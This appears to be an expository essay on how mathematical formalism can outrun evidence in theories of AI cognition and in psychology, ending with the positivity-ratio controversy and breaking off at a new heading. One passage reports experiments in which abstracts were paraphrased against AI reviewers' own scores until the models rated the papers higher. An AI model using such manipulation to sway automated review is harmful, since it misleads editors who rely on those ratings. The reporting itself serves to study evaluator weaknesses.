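# When mathematical formalism outruns the evidence in theories of machine cognition

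## What it means for mathematics to outrun evidence

Researchers often use geometry, physics, probability or information theory to describe how an AI model thinks or behaves. For example, they place concepts on circles, assign potentials to answers and count knowledge in bits. A formalism, or system of mathematical definitions and equations, can make such a description exact. The formalism outruns the evidence when its equations imply more than anyone has measured.

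Most of the recent work concerns language models, AI systems trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers can study a model from outside, through behavioural data (records of what it answers or does), or from inside, through its representations, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that encode inputs and concepts. They have unusually good access to the inside. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, researchers can record every number in the system, so the obstacle is complexity rather than secrecy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn and think parts of it are already visible. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that there is still no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form concepts.

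### Three borrowed languages

Geometers treat representations as points in a space and look for shapes among them. Inside language models, for example, the vectors for the months of the year form a circle, with December next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived this circle from the fact that how often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on how many months separate them. When those frequencies are suitably normalised and arranged in a twelve-by-twelve table, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Any such table breaks down into sine and cosine waves. A word-embedding model, a simple program that learns one vector per word purely from which words occur together, ends up with the strongest waves as its coordinates. A sine and a cosine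 that each complete one cycle per year place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle.

Physicists have applied the ideas of potential and equilibrium to language models. A potential gives each state of a system a number, like height on a hillside, and the system tends to move downhill. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a potential in a model's answers to a word puzzle. They gave the model a word whose letters add up to 100 (A is 1, Z is 26), such as WIZARDS, and asked for another, such as BUZZY. They repeated this thousands of times to estimate how likely the model was to move from one word to another. They then tested for detailed balance, a property of physical systems at equilibrium in which the system moves from state f to state g as often as from g back to f. When detailed balance holds, the logarithm of the forward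 probability over the backward one equals the difference in potential, V(f) − V(g), up to a choice of scale.

In information theory, surprisal measures how unexpected an event is. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is its probability in context, so a word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprisal and a word with probability 1/1024 carries 10. Psycholinguists built a theory of reading on this measure. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, describe its core claim as that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal, and that reading slows accordingly.

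### What the equations can add

Detailed balance is a definition, and it has consequences that a remark like "the model has a sense of direction" lacks. For any three words, the probabilities of moving from each word to the next, multiplied together, must give the same product in both directions round the triangle, whatever the heights are. A model that tended to cycle through three words in a fixed order would fail this test, and Song and colleagues could check for that without estimating any heights.

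Mathematics can also predict patterns that nobody built into it. The weaker waves in the months calculation predict ripples on top of the circle, and the same reasoning applied to historical years predicts particular looping curves. Karkada and colleagues found both in real embeddings. They also deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, which should have destroyed the circle if it came from those sentences alone, but the circle remained. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year, which together carry information about the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from months to musical chords, where it yields the circle of fifths.

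This is roughly what Simon and colleagues ask of a mature theory: unambiguous statements about quantities, claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and open admission of where the theory stops working. Equations can also serve only as decoration, a habit the economist Paul Romer named "mathiness".

A useful equation can still go beyond the evidence in three ways. Its symbols may not correspond to what was measured, it may fit the data well without describing the mechanism that produced them, and researchers may claim it holds for cases they haven't tested.

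### From symbol to measured quantity

A measurement assumption is the claim that a symbol in a theory corresponds to a particular quantity in the data. When an experiment on alertness contradicts a psychological theory, its defenders can reply that the measure of alertness was bad, not the theory. Maria Robinson and colleagues discuss this problem in the Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*. Defenders of a mathematical theory can make the same reply. A utility function, for example, assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, but researchers observe only choices, not the numbers. Without a sound link to data, even a very precise figure can be meaningless. One example is the critical positivity ratio, a supposed tipping point for human flourishing that psychologists took from equations for fluid flow.

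Surprisal theory shows how much can depend on the link. The p in a word's surprisal, −log p, has to come from some language model, and the formula doesn't specify which one. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proved that this freedom makes the theory tautological. For any pattern of reading difficulty d, one can give each possible next word a probability proportional to e^(−d). Under mild technical conditions, the result is a valid language model in which each word's surprisal equals its difficulty plus a constant for that context, which is the relation the theory predicts.

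Suppose that after "The dog chewed the" readers find "bone" easy (difficulty 1), "shoe" harder (2) and "moon" hardest (3), and that no other word is possible. The recipe gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals, in natural logarithms, are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, one unit apart like the difficulties. If readers had found "moon" easiest and "bone" hardest, the recipe would have worked equally well, with the probabilities of those two words swapped.

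Cotterell argues that the theory became testable in practice through an assumption researchers rarely wrote down, that the right model is the one closest to the text people actually produce. Models that predict text better should then predict reading times better. At first they did, but in 2023 Oh and Schuler reported that the match improves with model size only up to a point and then gets worse. Later work found the same decline across four families of models and four collections of reading data. Others reply that the middle layers of large models (the intermediate stages of their computation) still match reading times well, but this does not save the assumption, which was about closeness to text. The evidence counts against this assumption but leaves the formula untouched, because someone can always propose another model to supply p.

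Buxó-Lugo and colleagues raise a related worry, that language models can work differently even when their outputs agree. They ran three models of similar size on 3,085 sentences that people had also completed. The final probabilities of two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92, but Pythia's built up gradually from layer to layer while GPT-2's changed sharply near the end. That correlation is reassuring for researchers who only want to estimate how expected a word is, but less so for those who want to explain how readers form those expectations, since different processes can produce nearly the same probabilities.

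### From good fit to mechanism

Suppose four models, of sizes 1 to 4 in some unit, score 20, 35, 45 and 50 on a test. The curve y = 22.5x − 2.5x² gives all four scores exactly. The 22.5 and the 2.5 are free parameters, which are numbers chosen to make a formula match the data. Fit is how closely the formula reproduces the data used to choose them. The best straight line, y = 12.5 + 10x, also has two free parameters but misses every score by 2.5 points. The curve therefore fits better. It also does better on held-out data, which researchers set aside while fitting a model and then use to test it. If we fit both formulas to the first three sizes only, the curve correctly predicts 50 at size 4, while the line predicts about 58.

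At size 8, the line predicts a score of 92.5, while the curve predicts 20, which means that a model twice as large as any yet tested would do no better than the smallest. Adding any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to the curve gives another formula that passes through all four points, because the added term is zero at each of them. At size 8 that product is 840, so a multiple of 0.05 raises the curve's prediction from 20 to 62. For every possible score at size 8, there is a formula that predicts it and fits the four points perfectly, but none of these formulas explains why larger models score higher.

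For decades, psychologists cited good fits to data as support for mathematical theories. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler called this a mistake. A good fit alone does not show how flexible the theory is (which results it could not have fitted), how firmly the data rule out those results, or how likely those results were to begin with. As Roberts wrote in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, "A too-flexible theory can fit anything." If a theory could have fitted any plausible outcome, its fit to the actual data provides very little support for it.

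Roberts and Pashler think a better test starts by working out which outcomes the theory rules out. The researcher then asks whether the data fall clearly within the remaining outcomes, and whether some plausible result would have fallen outside them. They also claimed that no theory resting mainly on good fits seems to have led to demonstrable progress. That historical claim is much harder to establish than their logical point, which does not depend on it. For claims about patterns inside a network, a random baseline serves part of the same purpose. The researcher runs the same analysis on shuffled or random material, where the claimed structure should be absent. If shuffled labels also produce a circle, the circle is not evidence about how the network represents months.

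Passing all these tests can still leave the mechanism undetermined. A mechanism is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out from the other candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this in a network small enough that they could list the candidates. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for ways to read each circuit as a chain of logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, 45,543 in all. They had every weight (a number set by training) and every activation (a number the network computes when it runs), so the ambiguity did not come from missing data. None of the other small networks they tested had exactly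 one reading.

These are toy models, as Méloux and colleagues say, and large language models may behave differently. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem goes away with size. They also allow the pragmatic reply that an explanation may be good enough, without being the only one, if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets engineers change it. That seems fair, provided that nobody then presents such an explanation as the mechanism.

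### From the range tested to the range claimed

Size 8 lay outside the measured range, and measured constants can have the same problem when they are applied to a different set-up. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), researchers trained models on datasets of increasing size and recorded the most information each model could store. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with another family of small models and random labels. Capacity again grew nearly linearly, but at about 0.78 bits per parameter. The results do not contradict each other, since the set-ups differ. Only the linear relationship held in both, so a claim like "language models store 3.6 bits per parameter" needs to state its conditions.

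Song and colleagues go further beyond their evidence. Of the three models they gave the word puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash settled on 5 and 13 valid words in 20,000 attempts each, too few for much of a test. GPT-5 Nano produced 645, which gave 140 triangles to check out of some 44.5 million possible, and the two directions agreed within measurement error. They also searched for an explicit potential to describe the moves of an agent that writes mathematical formulas, and the best one had 49 parameters. Of 9,769 common moves, about 70% went downhill and 26% uphill, but these moves came from the same database used to find the potential, so the percentages show only how well the potential fits that data. From these tasks and some further ones, they propose detailed balance as a "universal conjecture" about text generation by language models. The triangle test is a good one,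 but its results support no more than a conjecture.

A theorist can also use a formalism without making an empirical claim. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) applies a geometric theory of concepts to language models and calls the application an interpretive lens, explicitly not an empirical claim about training.

### A theory that awaits its test

In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Kelly proposed that a model writing text follows a path through a landscape. Behaviours such as refusing, apologising or writing formally may sit in basins, regions of the landscape that are easy to enter and hard to leave. Kelly says that nobody has yet established this empirically, and proposes a way to test it.

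The method uses steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. A probe, a small program trained to read those activations, estimates how far the model is into a given mode M. Let R_in be the smallest push that moves this estimate across a fixed threshold into M within a set length of text, and R_out the smallest push that moves it back out. The asymmetry coefficient is A = R_out / R_in. If A is 2, leaving the mode takes twice as large a push as entering it.

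A value above 1 would not be enough, because simpler accounts can produce it too. Kelly therefore sets out what each of four accounts predicts:

| Account of why a mode persists | Where A exceeds 1 | How the model leaves | Does the route in matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: each token follows from the text so far | Nowhere | Smoothly | No |
| Training: developers reinforced entry more than exit | Only in modes such as refusal that alignment training shaped | Smoothly, with more effort | No |
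| Inertia: text already written keeps the model on course | Across modes | By gradual decay | No, once the context is the same |
| Landscape: the mode is a basin | Across modes | It holds, then gives way suddenly | Yes |

To test the landscape, experimenters would start with neutral modes that alignment training did not favour, such as wordiness or formality, and apply matched pushes in opposite directions. They would record each exit from start to finish and compare runs that reached the same state by different routes. It would count against the landscape if exits were smooth in every mode, if asymmetry appeared only in modes like refusal, or if the route made no difference. This design is respectable by Roberts and Pashler's standard because it identifies results that the theory rules out.

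The definitions need repair first. Kelly writes the coefficient as A(M, γ), where γ is the size of the push, but also defines each R as the smallest push that works. The push size cannot be both an input to R and its output. One could drop γ, or use the alternative Kelly mentions, which is to fix γ and count the tokens until the mode changes. A also depends on where the threshold is set. A probe might read 0.1 outside the mode and 0.9 inside it, and move in proportion to the push. With the threshold at 0.5, entry and exit need equal pushes. With the threshold at 0.3, entry needs a shift of 0.2 and exit needs 0.6, so A is 3 even though there is no basin. Evidence for a basin would have to come from the shape of the exit and the effect of the route, with the threshold fixed in advance.

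Kelly cites a proof that attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens, is equivalent to one step of a memory network built out of basins. As Kelly acknowledges, the proof covers the computation of a single token. This leaves a gap in the theoretical support, because the theory concerns long stretches of text.

Two other studies are relevant to the idea, but neither includes the test. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports separate basins for different languages in a model's activations. This fits the landscape picture but does not establish how hard it is to enter or leave a basin. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a model that researchers had steered into another language mostly stayed there after the steering stopped. But opening text in that language had the same effect on 11 of 12 prompts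 without steering, as the inertia account predicts.

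## How equations change readers' judgement of research

Until someone runs the test Kelly proposed, readers can judge the landscape theory only by its reasoning and presentation, and equations are part of both. A few researchers have studied whether equations change people's opinion of research regardless of what the equations mean.

### An experiment with a meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports the most direct experiment. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%, a doctorate for the rest) and some experience of reading research. For 50 cents each, they read two abstracts and rated the quality of the research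 from 0 to 100. Both abstracts came from real papers in good journals. One was about food sharing among the Meriam, a people of the Torres Strait in Australia, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a final sentence to it. The sentence contained an equation and a claim that this mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects". The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

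A reader's rating advantage is their score for the abstract with the equation minus their score for the abstract without it. Randomly assigning which abstract gets the equation keeps differences in quality between the two studies from biasing the average advantage. Suppose readers rate the food-sharing study 10 points higher, and the equation adds 5 points to either abstract. The advantage is then 15 for readers who see the equation on the food-sharing abstract and −5 for the others. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 5.

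| Field of degree | Readers | Mean advantage | Mean ± 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.0 to 11.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.5 to 22.3 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.7 to 7.7 |

The last column, calculated from Eriksson's means and standard deviations, gives a rough range for the true average in each group. The results match Eriksson's prediction that people from the humanities and social sciences would be impressed and people from mathematics and science would not. Differences between fields as large as these would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006). Practice at reading research did not seem to help. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, showed at least as strong an effect as those who had read 10 to 100.

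The average effect is small compared with the variation between readers, since the advantage each gave to abstracts with equations had a standard deviation of 21 points. The 13.9-point advantage comes from 31 people in a mixed category, and the true effect could easily be half that size or much larger. The readers also had nothing at stake and saw only abstracts, whereas a journal's reviewer has the whole paper and some reason to check it.

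A bigger problem with Eriksson's experiment, in some ways, is that the added sentence not only displayed an equation but also told readers that the researchers had developed a model. That sounds like extra work, and readers who believed it might reasonably have given credit for it. The sentence also made the abstract longer, and length can matter by itself. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports an experiment in which evaluators gave an average score of 4.29 to peer reviews that researchers had padded with useless text, and 3.73 to reviews without the padding. Length alone would not explain why the fields differed, but perhaps the scientists also gave credit for the extra sentence and then withdrew it when they saw that the equation made no sense. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need a version with the same sentence and no equation, and another with an equation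 that belonged there. Eriksson acknowledges that the experiment did not test the mechanism, and that something other than mathematical training may distinguish the groups.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest thing is a larger body of work on a different kind of decoration.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Good explanations gave a reason, such as that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions also attributed the effect to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which explained nothing further. The irrelevant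 neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it.

This effect has held up fairly well. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested the same hypothesis by a somewhat different method, known as a conceptual replication. They registered their plan in advance and collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high-school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among laypeople. Several follow-up studies they cite, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of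 neuroscience explanations* by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), found that the length of the explanations does not account for the effect. But Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little support for the related belief that pictures of brain scans are unusually persuasive.

This makes Eriksson's result more plausible, since in both cases the people least able to evaluate the added material were the most impressed by it. But Väth and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about any experiment that uses a single equation. Ratings in their online study varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations. In a separate classroom experiment with 887 students over several years, they used only one finding, the curse of knowledge, and adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83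 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2. The pattern became clear only after about 400 ratings. A different nonsense equation might likewise have impressed Eriksson's readers much more, or not at all.

### Fewer citations for equation-heavy papers

Although equations may impress readers, Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, found that papers with more of them were cited less. They took all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, counted the equations set on their own lines, and looked up each paper's citations up to 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The percentages compound, so a paper that would otherwise get 45 citations would get about 32 with one more equation per page and 23 with two more. For citations from non-theoretical papers,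 the drop was 35%. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

The figures depend on how the data are analysed. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reran the analysis but let the effect of equations differ between journals, which fitted the data better. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, an additional equation per page was then associated with about twice as many citations. Gibbons also pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory than in experiments. Theoretical papers contain more equations, so citation counts cannot show whether readers are avoiding the equations or the theory.

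Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, examined the first 1,000 articles in each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*. They saw a slight decline in citations for equation-heavy articles but dismissed it because it was small compared with the spread between individual articles. This was the wrong comparison, because a wide spread is compatible with a real difference in averages if there are enough articles. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, applied their original statistical method to the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer and colleagues replied in 2016 that a correlation would not show that equations cause the loss, and they are right about that. Higginson and Fawcett had estimated how many more citations some of the physicists would have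 received with half the density of equations, but the data support that estimate only if the equations themselves deter readers.

These findings seem to conflict with Eriksson's because the studies measured different things. Eriksson asked people who would never need to use the research for their first impression of its quality. A citation usually means that another scientist found the paper, took something from it and thought it worth mentioning. A biologist can admire a page of equations without reading it. The populations also differ, since most of the citing biologists would belong in Eriksson's science group, where the equation brought no advantage. And citation studies include only published papers, so they would miss any help that equations gave in getting past reviewers.

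Citations do not show that readers understood or checked the mathematics. Psychologists widely cited the critical positivity ratio, for example, despite the flawed equations behind it.

### Mathiness

Romer uses "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves "ample room for slippage" between what the prose claims and what the mathematics establishes. In a mathematical theory, the words and symbols are tightly linked. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) applies the term to mathematics in AI research that obscures or impresses when it should clarify.

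A well-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, an optimizer, or procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. The paper reported strong experimental results and a theorem about convergence, roughly a guarantee that the procedure settles towards the best solution. The theorem assumed a convex problem, in which the error forms a single bowl and a procedure that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong valley. The paper was mainly about deep networks, whose error surfaces are not convex, so even a correct theorem would have had little bearing on its main results. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but researchers kept using Adam because it worked in practice, which suggests that the theorem had contributed little to the case for it.

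Lipton and Steinhardt also give a less obvious example. Researchers argued that networks are difficult to train because of saddle points, where the error surface curves up in some directions and down in others, rather than poor local minima (valleys that are not the deepest). As evidence, they cited work in statistical physics and stated that in high dimensions all local minima probably have an error "very close to that of the global minimum". This could mean that the gap shrinks to nothing as the number of dimensions grows, which someone could prove, or that the gap happens to be small for typical settings, which someone would have to measure. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the second reading was at least partly right, but without a stated theorem they could not be sure what the claim was.

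Lipton and Steinhardt include their own work among their examples of unnecessary mathematics. Steinhardt had discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" in a paper where, by their account, the topic had limited relevance to the algorithm. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. This is an anecdote, and Lipton and Steinhardt say they are only speculating that such habits are becoming more common. They chose examples from established researchers and did not measure how common the problem was.

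The colleague's advice could still work on reviewers of machine learning papers, even though they would mostly fall into the group that Eriksson's equation failed to impress. A reader with mathematical training can see fairly quickly that an equation has undefined symbols and no connection to the text. A theorem about convex problems in a paper about neural networks is harder to dismiss, because it is meaningful mathematics on a related subject. To object to it, the reviewer has to compare its assumptions with the experiments, and Eriksson did not test whether readers do that.

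### When language models write and review

Language models have made technical-looking text much easier to produce, which affects the cues readers usually rely on to judge research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared manuscripts written with and without a language model's help in three repositories. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue when the manuscript was written without a model, but it often concealed weak work when a model had helped. Promotional language followed the same pattern. The authors worry that editors will now rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt unknown researchers with good ideas.

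Publication is a rough measure of quality, and the study covers only prose, so it doesn't show how many formal theories there are or how many are unsound. But language models write equations about as easily as paragraphs, so elaborate formalism has probably stopped being a reliable sign of effort, as elaborate prose has.

The reader of a paper may now be a language model. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI reviewers gave higher ratings after researchers reworded abstracts to stress novelty or to overclaim. In one, Kaneko (2026) repeatedly paraphrased only the abstracts, using the models' own scores as feedback and trying to preserve the meaning. Three models then rated the full papers higher.

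The closest of these experiments to Eriksson's is Al-Amodi's bachelor's thesis, *Surface or Substance?* (2026), in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, scored conference abstracts from 1 to 100. Removing figures such as percentages and dataset sizes lowered scores by about 2 points on average, and adding plausible figures to abstracts that had none raised them by about 1.6. Al-Amodi treats this as a bias towards surface features, but that is only partly convincing, because a reported improvement of 23% is more informative than an unspecified one, and a careful human reviewer might reward it too. A meaningless equation adds no such information, so repeating Eriksson's experiment with current AI reviewers would be a cleaner test.

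## Three cases of physics equations in psychology and neuroscience

Eriksson's readers spent a few minutes with an equation that meant nothing in its context. The equations behind the critical positivity ratio had no better connection to emotions, yet over several years psychologists cited the paper more than 300 times before a full critique appeared. Its history can be compared with those of two broader theories, one describing minds as settling into low points of a potential and the other describing them as minimising a "free energy".

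### Emotions and heated fluid

In *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* (2005), the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish when it lies outside that range. They applied the lower threshold to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Both numbers came from equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 for a layer of fluid heated from below:

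dX/dτ = −σX + σY

dY/dτ = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dτ = −bZ + XY

The left-hand sides are rates of change in rescaled time, τ. X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and its temperature differences. The number r grows with the temperature difference between the bottom and the top, and σ and b are constants for a given fluid and flow. The physicist Alan Sokal explained in *Physics envy in psychology* (2015) where the terms came from. Rayleigh wrote down the full equations for such a fluid in 1916. In 1962 Saltzman broke the flow into an infinite series of waves. He found by computer that in some conditions all but three of the variables die away, and Lorenz kept those three.

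Losada's data came from 60 eight-person business teams. In the 1990s, observers watched the teams' meetings through one-way mirrors and coded each remark as positive or negative, as about the speaker's side or others, and as inquiry or advocacy. Losada also counted "nexi", which seem to have been pairs of team members whose contributions were correlated over time. High-performing teams averaged 32 nexi, medium ones 22 and low ones 18. Losada set r equal to the number of nexi, relabelled X as inquiry–advocacy, Y as other–self and Z as "emotional space", and used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, values Saltzman had picked for illustration.

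The lower threshold follows in two steps. A heated fluid can circulate steadily, with all three rates of change at zero. The first equation then gives X = Y, the second Z = r − 1 and the third X² = b(r − 1). This steady flow becomes unstable when r passes

σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1),

which is 470/19, or about 24.74, for Losada's constants. Above that value the motion can be chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that tiny differences at the start grow rapidly. Fredrickson and Losada equated chaos with flourishing.

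Fredrickson and Losada still needed to turn r into a ratio of emotions. In 2004, Losada and Heaphy had supplied a formula for the ratio of positive to negative remarks. They took the steady value of Z, which is r − 1, subtracted 16, the value they had entered at the start of their simulation, and divided by b. The result is (r − 17)/b, or 0.375(r − 17), which equals 2.9013 when r = 24.7368. The upper threshold corresponds to r ≈ 48.03, where Fredrickson and Losada believed the chaos stopped.

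### What Brown, Sokal and Friedman found

In November 2011 Nick Brown, a master's student in positive psychology, emailed Sokal two pages of mathematical objections. The two then wrote a full critique with the psychologist Harris Friedman. *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2013) begins with the conditions for using equations of this kind. The variables must change smoothly, without jumps or randomness. Nothing outside the model can influence them much, and their rates of change can depend only on their present values. For a business meeting, the last condition amounts to assuming that nobody remembers what was said earlier. A theorist can argue for these conditions in advance or show from data that they hold. Losada did neither, and none of the three papers that developed the theory contains a record of X, Y and Z over time.

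The measurement assumptions fail for every symbol. If X and Y are ratios of one kind of remark to the other, they can't be negative, but in Lorenz's equations they take both signs. If they are differences, their size depends on whether one counts remarks per minute or per hour, which is not true of Lorenz's variables. Losada had defined Z as the ratio of positivity to negativity, yet in the simulation for high-performing teams it varies between about 10 and 50. The 2004 paper dealt with this by treating emotional space as something other than the ratio.

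Setting r equal to the number of nexi is stranger still, because that number depends on the size of the team. If nexi are ordered pairs of people, as Brown and colleagues tentatively infer, eight people can have at most 56. Five people can have at most 20 and a couple only two, so neither group could reach 24.74.

Losada and Heaphy's formula matched their data impressively in one respect. It gives ratios of 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the high, medium and low teams, and the observed ratios were 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363. But the formula is a straight line with an adjustable slope and height, which can be fitted exactly to any two points, so only the third point tests it. Losada and Heaphy also had no reason to subtract the starting value of 16, because the long-run range of a chaotic Lorenz system doesn't depend on where it starts. Brown and colleagues thought the arithmetic looked as if it had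 been devised afterwards to reproduce the data.

Even if we accept all this, 2.9013 does not follow, because it depends on constants that nobody had estimated from people. Setting σ to 16 gives a very similar chaotic system but raises the threshold to 4.17. Keeping σ at 10 but subtracting 15 instead of 16 raises it to 3.28.

Fredrickson and Losada also misunderstood the equations. They described the medium-performing teams, at r = 22, as caught in a repeating cycle, but a Lorenz system with that value settles to a fixed point. Chaos also does not end at r ≈ 48.03. An extremely narrow window of repeating motion occurs there, then chaos resumes, and the two alternate until r is at least about 200. Under the 2004 formula, the window corresponds to ratios from about 11.6347 to 11.6352. Taken literally, the theory implies that people would languish within that interval and flourish again just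 above it.

Others had raised doubts earlier, but the paper continued to spread. Luoma, Hämäläinen and Saarinen wrote in 2008 that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear, and in 2011 Andrés Navas published a shorter critique similar to Brown's.

### The partial withdrawal and the search for a tipping point

In *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* (2013), Fredrickson did not defend the mathematics, saying she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to do so alone. Losada declined the journal's invitation to reply, but told a student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, that new data from hundreds of teams supported a threshold of 3 (*UNC psychology professor reacts to criticism of research*, 2013). In the same article, Fredrickson said she had accepted Losada's earlier work because it had passed peer review. The two then issued a correction that withdrew the model and its predictions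 but kept the rest of the paper. By then the paper had 360 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*. Sokal found 508 in 2015, though some of the new ones were presumably critical.

Fredrickson kept the claim that a higher ratio is better "within bounds", and thought that whether a tipping point exists deserved further testing. The 2005 paper had included data from two samples, of 87 and 101 students, who reported their emotions for 28 days. The students whom a questionnaire classed as flourishing had average ratios of 3.2 in the first sample and 3.4 in the second, while the rest had 2.3 and 2.1. In each sample, the two averages fell on either side of the proposed tipping point of 2.9. Fredrickson wrote that if the mathematics was wrong, this may have been chance, "albeit chance striking twice".

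If flourishing rises steadily with the ratio, that would explain the result without any coincidence, because any division of the students into more and less flourishing groups will give the first group a higher average ratio. The averages also lie on either side of 2.5 and of 3.1. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, pointed out that sorting the students into two groups discarded the information needed to tell a steady rise from a sudden one.

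They also argued that the same data are evidence against a tipping point. If there were one at 2.9013, nearly all the students who were not flourishing should fall below it. Fredrickson no longer had the raw data, so Brown and colleagues estimated the spread of the ratios from the published averages and test statistics, assuming that it was equal in both groups. With a normal distribution, about 36% of the students who were not flourishing would have been above the threshold. That figure is rough, because a normal distribution that wide also includes negative ratios, which are impossible. But given this spread, some of these students must have had ratios of at least 3.68 in one sample and 4.61 in the other, whatever the shape of the distribution.

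Fredrickson also cited studies in which the benefits of a higher ratio levelled off or reversed. Among 595 retail employees in Portugal, for example, creativity peaked at a ratio of 3.6. Some of this curvature comes from the choice of scale. Ratios of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to 50%, 75% and 90% positive emotions. If creativity rose steadily with the percentage, it would rise more between ratios of 1 and 3 than between 3 and 9, so a graph against the ratio would flatten out even if nothing special happened at 3. When Brown and colleagues replotted the Portuguese data against the percentage of positive emotions, a small but statistically significant curvature remained, but there was no jump.

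A study of 239 adults of different ages makes a universal threshold still less plausible. A dividing line near 3 fit the young adults fairly well, but even languishing middle-aged and older people had average ratios of about 3 or more, as Fredrickson acknowledged. The theory also concerns what happens to a person whose ratio changes, while most of the data compare different people, a distinction the psychologist Carol Nickerson stressed in a comment on the dispute.

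Other comments defended mathematical modelling more generally. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen agreed that nobody had justified the use of the Lorenz equations, but argued that a model can be useful for reasoning even if it does not fit data, and that physicists too get their models by fitting equations to observations. In reply, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) pointed out in *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism* that Lorenz had not fitted his equations to observations. He started from well-tested laws of fluid motion and simplified them. Losada took over the simplified equations without any laws of emotion from which to derive them, and I think this was the central failure.

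Two modest claims survive. Brown and colleagues never disputed that people with a higher ratio of positive to negative emotions usually do better, and Fredrickson's older theory, that positive emotions broaden attention and build lasting resources, did not depend on the equations.

### Catastrophe theory and the frightened dog

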